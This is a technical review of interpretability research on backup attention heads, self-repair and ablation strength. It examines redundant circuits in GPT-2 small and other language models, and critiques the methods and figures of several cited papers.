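No other circuit has a comparable list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues needed a different standard to test them. They removed four classes of heads from GPT-2 small, one class at a time. After each removal, they froze each remaining head in turn and measured the additional loss. They then checked whether growth, measured on separate prompts, ranked the heads in the same order. Across three prompt formats for each class, the rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The average was about 0.2 for name movers and for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads. Growth is therefore a weak predictor of which individual heads compensate, even for the name movers.

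They also tested eight other models on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by growth. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the induction heads with ten random heads, but growth was the best of the six selection methods in only four, and by a negligible margin in two of those. Averaged over model families, removing the heads chosen by growth did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with 6.9 times for heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model. The test also measures success by damage, a criterion Gong and colleagues had rejected for identifying backups in the IOI circuit because removing unrelated heads can do even more harm.

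The method also depends on knowing at least some of the main heads beforehand. Starting with just one name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out main ones, and adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. Backups also make the main heads hard to find by ablating one head at a time, which Wang and colleagues avoided by measuring direct effects on the logits.

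### Joint damage above and below the sum

A simpler way to detect substitutes is to compare the damage from ablating a group with the sum of the damage from ablating its members one at a time. Gong and colleagues report these losses in logit difference for the IOI heads:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
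| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint loss for all eleven heads is nearly twice the sum, as expected if the two groups replace each other. The first row shows how this test can miss substitutes. The three name movers do the same job, but their joint loss is no larger than the sum because the backups compensate when all three are removed. A joint loss close to the sum may therefore mean that the group is too small. Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half of the original logit difference of 2.57, so other components can also supply the answer.

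Joint damage can be less than the sum of the separate damages when head A passes information to head B and the model needs both. Removing either head stops the model from using that information, so removing the other does no further harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern when they noised all 36 pairings of the four S-inhibition heads with the nine earlier heads that supply their information. In every pair, the joint damage was below the sum, by between 0.004 and 0.503.

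A group of heads that becomes harmful when another group is missing can produce the same pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the score by 4.75, ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, and ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads help while the circuit is intact but push the model toward the wrong name once the circuit is gone, so ablating them then raises the score by about 1.08.

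Two recent papers nevertheless interpret joint damage below the sum of the individual damages as redundancy. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that distinguishes particle jets produced by top quarks from other jets. They ablated pairs of attention heads and called a pair redundant if the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the two single losses. They reason that when one head is missing, the other partly compensates. But compensation would make each single loss small and the joint loss larger than their sum, not smaller as they found.

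Their strongest cases have a further problem. The sums in their table imply that ablating the first layer's two main heads separately causes losses of 1.51 and 0.73, but ablating both causes a loss of only 0.73. Removing the second head would then undo half the damage from removing the first. In all four pairs of heads from the same layer, the joint loss equals the smaller of the two single losses to within rounding. Neither substitution nor a chain predicts this. One possible explanation is a software error in which masking the second head in a layer restored the first, so the experiment removed only one head.

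Rai and Ganguly also report that the paired heads have similar average outputs, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.95. Similar outputs are compatible with redundancy, but the two heads may instead add to each other's effect.

The other paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ablated pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B and divided the damage from ablating both by the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. They call pairs with a low ratio "mutually substitutable backup heads" and cite earlier research on self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. But self-repair would again lead to a ratio above 1. In one of their pairs, ablating the heads separately caused damage of 0.005 and 0.011, and ablating both caused only 0.004. The heads are in the same layer,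 so neither can receive the other's output. More likely, their effects partly cancel.

The ratio is also hard to interpret because Jain and colleagues measured damage with KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. Removing two heads that push the logits equally in the same direction therefore does four times the damage of removing one, which gives a ratio of 2 even if the heads don't interact. The ratio is 1 if they push in unrelated directions and 0 if they push in opposite directions. The pair that Jain and colleagues consider most synergistic has a ratio of 1.74, which two independent heads could produce.

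In both papers, the researchers removed heads, so neither result is good evidence that the heads are substitutes. The label would be correct if they had restored heads instead. Restoring either member of an OR gate recovers the whole output, so restoring both recovers less than the sum of the two separate effects.

### Which backups depend on the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how the effects of individual heads in the IOI circuit change when the name movers are removed. Their results provide a separate check on the backups because they replaced activations with those from a prompt containing three unrelated names, whereas Gong and colleagues mainly replaced them with zeros.

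Ablating the name movers increased the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of 10.6 and 11.9 by 0.10 and 0.07. Head 11.2 changed from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). This is a large interaction, but the head's effect shrank in magnitude, so a growth score based only on the logit difference would rank it below a head that did nothing. Gong and colleagues' score covers the whole vocabulary and might still detect the change.

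The largest reported change was in negative name mover 10.7, whose effect went from −1.25 to +0.27. So the head that does most to preserve the answer may be one that stops opposing it. Gong and colleagues treat a rival method's selection of 10.7 as a mistake. That makes sense if the aim is to find replacements for the name movers, but not if it is to explain why the model still succeeds.

For heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, the interaction with the name movers was at most 0.02 in either direction. All three were among the four backups that already resembled name movers in the intact model. They contributed about as much before the ablation as after it.

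## Whether backups switch on or were active all along

Neither these three heads nor head 10.7 behaved as the word "backup" suggests, like a component that waits in reserve and switches on when another fails. The first study of compensation in a larger model described it in roughly those terms, but a paper from October 2026 argues that the apparent switching results from how researchers ablate.

### The Hydra effect and later studies of self-repair

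McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer this way removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

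Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the explanation for GPT-2 small, cannot explain this compensation in general.

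McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with an output y = x + f, where x is normally u and an experimenter sets it to 0. In one version, f = −x, so y is 0 before and after the ablation. In the other, f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, so y stays at u. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both versions, but the first f cancels x in every normal run, while the second is 0 until someone intervenes.

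In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the model predicted better without the head.

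Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms that compensate for a removed head. One is LayerNorm, the rescaling step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes logits. A head whose output aligns with that of the other components makes the stream larger. Removing the head shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies whatever remains, even if no other component changes its output. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat that figure as a rough indication.

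In the other mechanism, a small number of neurons partly erase what a head writes. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron that reads the head subtracts 0.7x, together they add 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neurons responsible changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160m, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

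### A scale for the strength of an intervention

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation has a single mechanism, in which the compensating components already oppose the main component in the intact model and an ablation only releases that opposition. If so, the erasing neurons would be the general case rather than one mechanism among several.

A single ablation cannot test this idea, because it gives only one point besides the normal run. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked for a verdict. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. The strength of an intervention on such a neuron is

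λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where v is the value the experimenter gives the neuron, m is the midpoint between its normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the present one. At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

Suppose that the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one.

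| Value given to the neuron | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation acts here as an exaggerated "false" rather than removing the signal. It more than reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Mean ablation would give λ = 0 for this pair if the average over all statements were 2. For a pair with values of 2.6 and 2.4, the same replacement gives λ = −5 on the first statement, because the pair's two values are so close. Ahmad and colleagues found strengths as extreme as 5.1 in their data. Resampling from the same task has roughly even odds of preserving or reversing the signal, since a replacement from a statement of the same kind leaves λ near +1 and one from the opposite kind puts it near −1.

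With the main neuron held at λ, they then measured the contribution E of each later component, meaning how far the score for the right verdict falls when that component takes the value it would have on the partner statement. Within the range from −1 to +1, they propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here, *own* is what the component contributes through routes that don't involve the main neuron, and γ is its response to the main neuron's signal. A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

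A counterweight with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.6 contributes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 in a normal run, so it opposes the right answer. It contributes +0.2 when the signal is removed and +0.8 when the signal is reversed. On this account, the 0.2 is present all along, but in the normal run the larger response to the main neuron outweighs it. Someone who compared only the normal and ablated runs would see the contribution change from negative to positive and might conclude instead that a backup had switched on.

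One real example is a neuron in Gemma-2-9B whose output promotes the word "wrong". Its fitted values are own = −0.195 and γ = −0.653, which give −0.85 in the normal run, −0.20 without the signal and +0.46 with the signal reversed. It still opposes the right answer when the signal is absent, as does the strongest counterweight in each of the other three models. For these components, most of what looks like repair is weaker opposition rather than help.

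### How good the evidence for the law is

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, each a single neuron or a fixed pattern in the output of an attention head or MLP layer. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The relays weaken along with the main neuron, so they can't account for any compensation.

The count of 68 is weaker evidence for the law than it may seem, because a direction needed only a reliable slope to be included, not a good fit to a straight line. For one of the 68, the simplest version of the line explains only 7% of the variance. Prediction is a better test. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The typical error was about 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But these strengths lie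 between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do fairly well, and a curve with one extra term had squared errors about a sixth as large. Beyond −1 the responses level off and the line no longer fits. "Roughly linear within the normal range" therefore describes the result better than "law" does.

Each point is also an average over about 500 pairs of statements, so it could rise smoothly even if a component switched on abruptly at a different strength for each pair. The lines make a common threshold unlikely, but they don't rule out abrupt switches on individual prompts.

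The choice of components is a further limit. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions for their readable meanings, that is, for raising or lowering words such as "true" and "fake", and all the main experiments concern one task. Their check on GPT-2 small is useful because other researchers had already chosen the task and most of the heads. They varied the signal of the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and tested ten heads in the two layers above. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. Head 10.7, the negative name mover, had a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest. (The seven also include the third name mover, 10.0, and head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a backup although it isn't among the eight that Wang and colleagues named.)

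Of the three exceptions, heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from noise. The third, the second negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response. The response became straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled 10.7, so 11.10 had apparently been reacting to the main heads through 10.7. All ten heads had reliable slopes in another version of the analysis, which took the replacement values from the altered model, so the figure of seven depends on where those values come from.

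Ahmad and colleagues also looked for the coupling in the weights. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the main neuron's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation, but it doesn't show what the connection does, because the alignment has no sign and a dormant backup suppressed by the main neuron would need the same connection.

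### Four patterns behind one result

The opposing account, that ablation recruits dormant backups, is closer to this law than the two papers' language suggests. The proof in *Conditional Co-Ablation* used the output q + (1 − q)b, where q is the main signal and b the backup. Ablating the backup changes this output by 1 − q. With λ in place of q, the backup's contribution is 1 − λ, which is the law of Ahmad and colleagues with own = 1 and γ = −1, so a perfectly dormant backup can also be a perfect counterweight. Whether a component was active beforehand depends on its contribution at λ = +1, which is own + γ, so a negative slope alone does not settle the question.

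| Pattern | Contribution at λ = +1 | At +½ | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition that fades | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Backup that grows gradually | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Component that always helps | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first three patterns show the same rise of 0.4 when the signal disappears. Testing an intermediate signal strength distinguishes the gradual backup from the switch, and the normal run distinguishes both from fading opposition.

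Gong and colleagues tested intermediate strengths. They scaled the name movers' outputs down to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of normal and measured the loss from ablating a backup at each stage. The average loss rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Ahmad and colleagues would predict these nearly equal steps, which are evidence against a single threshold. They aren't evidence for opposition over a gradual backup, though, since the loss was already positive at normal strength.

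For individual heads, the pattern of the slopes can be compared with the pattern of the effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured with and without the name movers. The sizes aren't comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues altered only two of the three name movers.

| Head | Slope γ | Effect with name movers, then without | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | −1.25, then +0.27 | opposes, then helps slightly |
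| 11.2 | −0.127 | −0.36, then +0.24 | opposes, then helps |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | +0.05, then +0.31 | helps slightly, then more |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | changes by at most 0.02 | nearly constant |
| 10.1 | not reliable | changes by at most 0.02 | nearly constant |
| 10.6 | not reliable | rises by 0.10 | disputed |

Neither account fits all six heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 behave as Ahmad and colleagues describe. Head 10.2 has the slope of a counterweight but doesn't oppose the answer in the intact model, so it is better described as a gradual backup. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 were already doing the job in the intact model.

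The findings truly conflict only on head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 when they removed the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured direct contributions, while Ahmad and colleagues left 10.0 working and measured total effects. These differences could explain the conflict. Removing all three heads in stages and measuring both the direct contribution and the total effect of 10.6 would probably settle it.

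There is also some direct evidence that certain heads are suppressed in the intact model. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which is equivalent to zeroing everything in between, the backups began copying names. They suggest that a name mover may output a signal that its task is done, and that later heads become active only if this signal is absent. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a component could exist, and their results do not rule out one that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

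### Which components belong in the circuit

A component that opposes the answer in a normal run belongs in the circuit under any definition, because the model's score depends on it. Researchers can find it without first removing other components if they count both positive and negative effects. A search that keeps only helpful components will miss it, and the resulting circuit may score higher than the full model.

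A component that always helps is redundant but not a backup, and it also belongs in the circuit. Membership depends on the purpose of the explanation only for a truly dormant component, like the backup in Model 2. Part of the disagreement over whether to include "the backups" is therefore about heads that were active all along.

A few components are harder to classify. One attention direction in Llama-3-8B has own = +0.002 and γ = −0.002, so its two influences cancel in a normal run. It therefore looks like a dormant backup, although it is responding to the main neuron the whole time. Its effects are tiny, but the same cancellation could make larger components look dormant too.

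### How the ablation value changes the scores

The strength of an intervention affects every test that removes something. In an example model, component A at strength λ adds 2λ to the score, a counterweight B adds −1.4λ, and a third component adds a constant 1. The proposed circuit contains A and the third component but not B. The table shows the result of each test at a given strength of A. For whole-circuit removal, the third component is also set to 0.

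| λ of component A | Full model | Circuit | Single-removal loss | Incompleteness score | Score left after whole-circuit removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (A intact) | 1.6 | 3.0 | – | 1.4 | – |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −2 | −0.2 | −3.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The model and the circuit are the same in every row, but the results change with λ. Reversing A's signal (λ = −1) makes A look twice as necessary as removing it (λ = 0) does. The completeness test with K = {A} shows no gap at λ = 0, even though the circuit omits B, but a large one at λ = −1. Removing the whole circuit suggests that the rest of the model can do none of the task. Reversing the circuit's signal instead makes the rest appear to do most of the task alone, because B opposes the reversed signal and so pushes toward the right answer.

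More generally, if a circuit leaves out one component, the gap between circuit and model is the size of that component's contribution at the chosen strength λ, |own + γλ|. For the Gemma neuron above, the gap is 0.85 with the main neurons intact, 0.20 with their signal removed and 0.46 with it reversed. It disappears at λ = −0.3.

Averaging over prompts removes part of the problem. A fixed replacement value that lands at −2 on one statement lands at +2 on its partner, so with balanced pairs and linear responses the average equals the result at 0, and zero and mean ablation should agree. Exchanging the two signals lands at −1 on every prompt, so averaging doesn't cancel it. Corrupting a prompt by swapping its two names reverses the signal, while using three unrelated names comes closer to removing it. This may be why the two corruptions ranked heads differently in the experiments of Vaidyanathan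 and colleagues.

The same distinction affects one of the main figures in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which attributes 53–57% of the models' scores to the main neurons. Ahmad and colleagues measured this by reversing the signal. If the response is linear, removing the signal would lower the scores by only about half as much. At a strength of −3, Llama-3-8B lost 118% of its score and favored the wrong verdicts.

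Real ablations often fall outside the range in which averaging helps. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced name mover 9.6 with its mean, 40% of the prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to +1, compared with 8% for 9.9. A comparison of how necessary those two heads are would partly reflect that difference. Rescaling adds another difference, this time between ablation methods. For one Pythia-160m head that Rushing and Nanda examined, LayerNorm amplified the remaining signal on every token under zero ablation but on 91% under resampling. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale factor fixed.

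The replacement value also affects rankings. When Gong and colleagues used single ablations to look for the known backups, the AUC was 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means. Ranking by growth after removing the name movers gave a steadier AUC of 0.94 to 0.97, probably because subtracting one measurement from the other partly cancels whatever the replacement value adds to both.

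## Nearly separate circuits for the same task

Besides backups for particular heads, a network could have several whole circuits that each do the task from start to finish. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Chen, Yang and colleagues, who combined noising and denoising) reports finding such circuits in GPT-2 small. It concludes that no single circuit underlies a behavior, and that the alternatives are all active in a normal run. Its experiments support the first conclusion better than the second, and some of its results suggest that the circuits have more in common than their edge lists do.

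### A search that avoids edges it has already used

The search builds on DiscoGP, a method by Yu and colleagues that gives every edge in the network a probability of belonging to the circuit and adjusts these probabilities by training. A circuit scores well if it gives the same answers as the full model, it has few edges, and the rest of the network cannot choose between the possible answers without it.

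Chen, Jin and colleagues add a penalty for reusing edges. If R is the set of edges that earlier circuits use, the penalty is

(1/|E|) · Σ p(e), summed over the edges e in R,

where p(e) is the edge's current probability and |E| is the number of edges in the network. An edge in R can still enter the new circuit, but only if it helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

The circuit must also work with every other edge set to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues call such a circuit a "sheaf". The requirement comes from Yu and colleagues, who supported their case for zero ablation with measurements showing that gentler replacements change an edge's signal only a little. On IOI, the signal had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with its replacement from a corrupted prompt and 0.943 with its mean, compared to 0.597 with its value on an unrelated sentence. But two prompts that differ only in a few names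 should produce similar signals, and the small remaining difference may contain everything that matters for the task. The high similarity therefore doesn't establish that the replacement still carries information about the answer.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

For IOI, the search found two circuits that each chose the right name over the wrong one on every prompt. Circuit A has 1,158 edges and circuit B has 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the network. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them.

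Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and the real circuits share twice as many, although Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. This pair is also an extreme case. The first two circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5% without the penalty, and by 12.9% in the main series of runs with it.

The circuits are separate only in their connections. A includes 68% of the network's nodes and B includes 73%, and the overlap between these sets is 64%. The two circuits would look quite similar if they were described as lists of heads and MLP layers.

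The search gave similar results on other tasks. In the table, gender agreement means continuing "Margaret is describing" with "herself" instead of "himself", and noun agreement means continuing "This woman sees these" with "eyes" instead of "eye". The docstring task is to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The last three columns show results from 20 more runs with the penalty.

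| Task | Accuracy of the pair | Overlap of the pair | Average edges per circuit | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| Gender agreement | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 765 | 15 | 5,791 |
| Noun agreement | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 431 | 17 | 3,440 |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 1,000 | 18 | 7,314 |

Chen, Jin and colleagues interpret the small number of edges shared by all 20 circuits as evidence against a common core. But this number can only fall as runs are added, and it falls quickly even if nearly every circuit uses the same edges. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The IOI circuits were also not drawn evenly from the whole network, since 20 random sets of the same size would together cover about 14,000 edges, almost twice as many as the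 circuits did.

The amount of overlap also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two different training goals. When the circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every word, all runs shared 226 edges, out of an average of 499 per circuit. When it only had to get the answer right, they shared 35 out of an average of 320. For ACDC, the overlap also depended on the ablation method. Runs that differed only in the order they tested heads within a layer shared 174 of 353 edges under resampling, but 302 of 2,195 under zero ablation.

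The paper attributes the greater agreement under the stricter goal to edges unrelated to the task. That may be part of the reason, but more circuits will also pass an easier test. Accuracy is an easy test here, because a circuit would score 100% even if its logit for the right name were only 0.01 higher than for the wrong name on every prompt.

### Why removing one circuit disables the other

The network's accuracy is 46.2% without circuit A and 45.8% without circuit B, both slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This is unexpected if B can do the task alone, because about 93% of B lies outside A and remains when A is removed.

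The leftover network's accuracy is low partly because the search trains for this result. DiscoGP, designed by Yu and colleagues, pushes the leftover network toward giving every possible answer the same probability, so an accuracy near 50% is close to the training target. The search is therefore rewarded for putting an edge into A if removing that edge disrupts the rest of the network, whether or not A needs it. This explains why the score is low, but not how B's remaining edges lose the ability to do the task.

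One possibility is that B needs some of the 96 shared edges, which are removed along with A. In the voting model, for example, two faithful circuits that both pass whole-circuit removal must have a voter in common. The other possibility is interference from the about 30,000 edges that belong to neither circuit. These edges are set to zero when B works alone, but they are active when A is removed from the full model and may push the model toward the wrong name.

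The two published results differ in both respects, so they can't distinguish these explanations. The table shows the two missing experiments. In every cell, the 1,193 edges found only in B are on and the 1,062 edges found only in A are off.

| | Edges in neither circuit are off | Edges in neither circuit are on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared edges on | 100% (B alone) | not reported |
| Shared edges off | not reported | 46.2% (model without A) |

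If B needs the shared edges, accuracy should be low in the bottom row and high in the top row. If the other edges interfere, accuracy should be low in the right column and high in the left. Low accuracy in both missing cells would mean both explanations are true. High accuracy in both would mean B can tolerate either change alone but not both together.

Another experiment in the paper favors the first explanation. It concerns three edges that appear in all 20 IOI circuits.

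### Three edges that do most of the work

Chen, Jin and colleagues tested the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits as a circuit of their own. These edges, about 1% of an average circuit, got over 90% of the prompts right. An exhaustive search among them then found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed these three edges from the circuits they found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded the edges from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. A and B almost certainly both contain some or all of the three, although the paper doesn't list the 96 shared edges. If so, removing A also removes edges that B can hardly perform the task without.

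Given these results, the low overlap may not mean that the circuits solve the task differently. Two circuits could share a small working core and each have about 900 other edges that contribute little, which would make their overlap tiny. The paper's appendix similarly says that the extra edges may be noise and that the shared ones may be "highly robust or essentially indispensable components", although the main text argues that no such components exist.

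The three edges form a chain:

input → first MLP layer → head 10.7 → output.

This is surprising because head 10.7 is the negative name mover that Wang and colleagues found to work against the right answer. The paper does not explain how a chain through this head could solve the task, but the chain's details suggest a simple mechanism.

An attention head has separate inputs for its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it passes on from there. The chain enters head 10.7 only through its values. With nothing feeding the queries and keys, every position gets the same attention score, so the head attends equally to all the tokens so far. The example sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens. "Mary" appears once and "John" twice, so the head gives 1/14 of its attention to "Mary" and 2/14 to "John".

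The head lowers the score of whatever token it attends to. *Copy Suppression* showed this from the model's weights by following the same path, from the first MLP layer through the head's values to the output. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its score one of the ten that fall most. In the three-edge circuit, "John" should therefore lose about twice as much as "Mary", which leaves "Mary" ahead. This chain relies only on how many times each name appears, so it needs no name movers or information about word order.

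This explanation is untested. If it is right, the three-edge circuit should fall to about chance when an extra sentence repeats "Mary" as well, because both names then occur twice. Wang and colleagues found that the full model still preferred the right name on 77% of such prompts.

In a normal run, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer, so it has opposite effects on the answer depending on whether the rest of the network is running. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a similar negative head in the larger GPT-2 medium that helps in normal runs, because it lowers the score of the repeated name instead.

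### Splitting the task by word order

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even the three-edge core is unnecessary. In IOI prompts, the right answer is either the first name in the sentence ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to") or the second ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to"). A search for circuits that had to handle only one of these orders found accurate ones without any of the three edges, using less than 3.5% of the network.

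But Wang and colleagues had mixed the orders to prevent the shortcut of choosing the same position every time. Splitting the prompts makes this shortcut possible again, and the new circuits may have learned it. Testing each circuit on prompts in the other order would show whether it has. A circuit that relies on position would get nearly all of them wrong, while one that detects the repeated name would still get them right.

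### An unexplained ablation result

The other argument against a core comes from removing the three edges from the full model, one or more at a time.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → first MLP layer | 99.9% |
| First MLP layer → values of head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| The two edges at head 10.7 | 31.6% |
| The first and last edges | 31.4% |
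| The first two edges | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The paper concludes that no single edge is indispensable, which is true of the full model. In the three-edge circuit, however, every edge is essential because together they form the only path from input to output. Removing edges one at a time is also poor evidence against the existence of a core, since the model might have a substitute for that core.

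The larger puzzle is why removing two edges does so much damage. The results look as if any two of the three edges are enough, but the edges form a chain. Removing one already breaks the chain, so removing another should make little difference. The chain also runs through a head that normally works against the right answer, so breaking it should help the model if it has any effect.

The paper's appendices don't explain this pattern. One possible explanation is that each removal reduces the model's preference for the right name by a similar amount, leaving it positive after one removal and negative after two. Accuracy would not reflect the partial damage from the first removal. But a third removal should then lower accuracy further, and it barely does (31.2%, compared with 31.3–31.6% after two).

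It is also odd that cutting the first edge, which is the first MLP layer's direct input from the text, lowers performance by just 0.1 percentage points here. Wang and colleagues found that this was the only MLP layer whose individual ablation hurt performance on the task. The layer does still receive the output of the first attention layer, though.

With two names to choose from, chance accuracy is 50%, so 31% is well below chance, although Chen, Jin and colleagues describe it as close. The damaged model ranks the wrong name higher on more than two thirds of prompts, so it can still tell the names apart. Without the core, the other edges evidently favor the wrong name, which gives some support to the interference explanation for circuits A and B as well.

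Until someone reproduces the table, an error in the evaluation is as plausible as an unknown interaction. An easy check would be to set the output of head 10.7 to zero. That removes everything the last two edges do, so if the table is right, it should be about as harmful as removing both edges. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated this head by resampling, the model's preference for the right name increased. Reporting the logit difference for each row would also show whether the single removals are harmless.

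### A theorem about matching circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to each logit on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. A network with E edges has very many possible circuits of s edges, and some of them must have nearly the same sum.

To make this precise, they divide the possible sums into boxes of width δ. The number of boxes is at most

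(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D,

where B is the largest contribution of any edge, D is the number of prompts times the number of logits, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must share a box, and their effects differ by at most δ on every logit. If one box contains enough circuits, some pair in it must also have few edges in common. Finally, suppose that the full model prefers its answer by a margin of at least γ on every prompt. Any circuit whose logits all stay within γ/2 of the model's then gives the same answers.

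The proof leaves out LayerNorm and assumes that contributions are additive, which rules out the backups, gates and votes that make redundancy hard to study. It also assumes much of what it is meant to show. Two circuits that share a box are similar to each other but not necessarily to the full model, since two circuits that both do nothing would also share a box. The theorem gets faithfulness by assuming that the circuits' logits are close to the model's, and its formal statement also assumes that two low-overlap sets of edges with matching effects exist.

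The counting argument is meant to supply such a pair, but the bound is too loose for a model of this size. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP layer, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. With just two boxes per logit and two logits per prompt, there are more boxes than circuits once the number of prompts reaches 79. Yu and colleagues used 1,280 prompts in each IOI evaluation. Real contributions probably follow similar patterns across prompts and so would fill far fewer boxes, but the proof doesn't show this. The theorem describes one way separate circuits could arise, and evidence that they do has to come from experiments.

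### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every circuit instead of searching for a few. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that made no mistakes.

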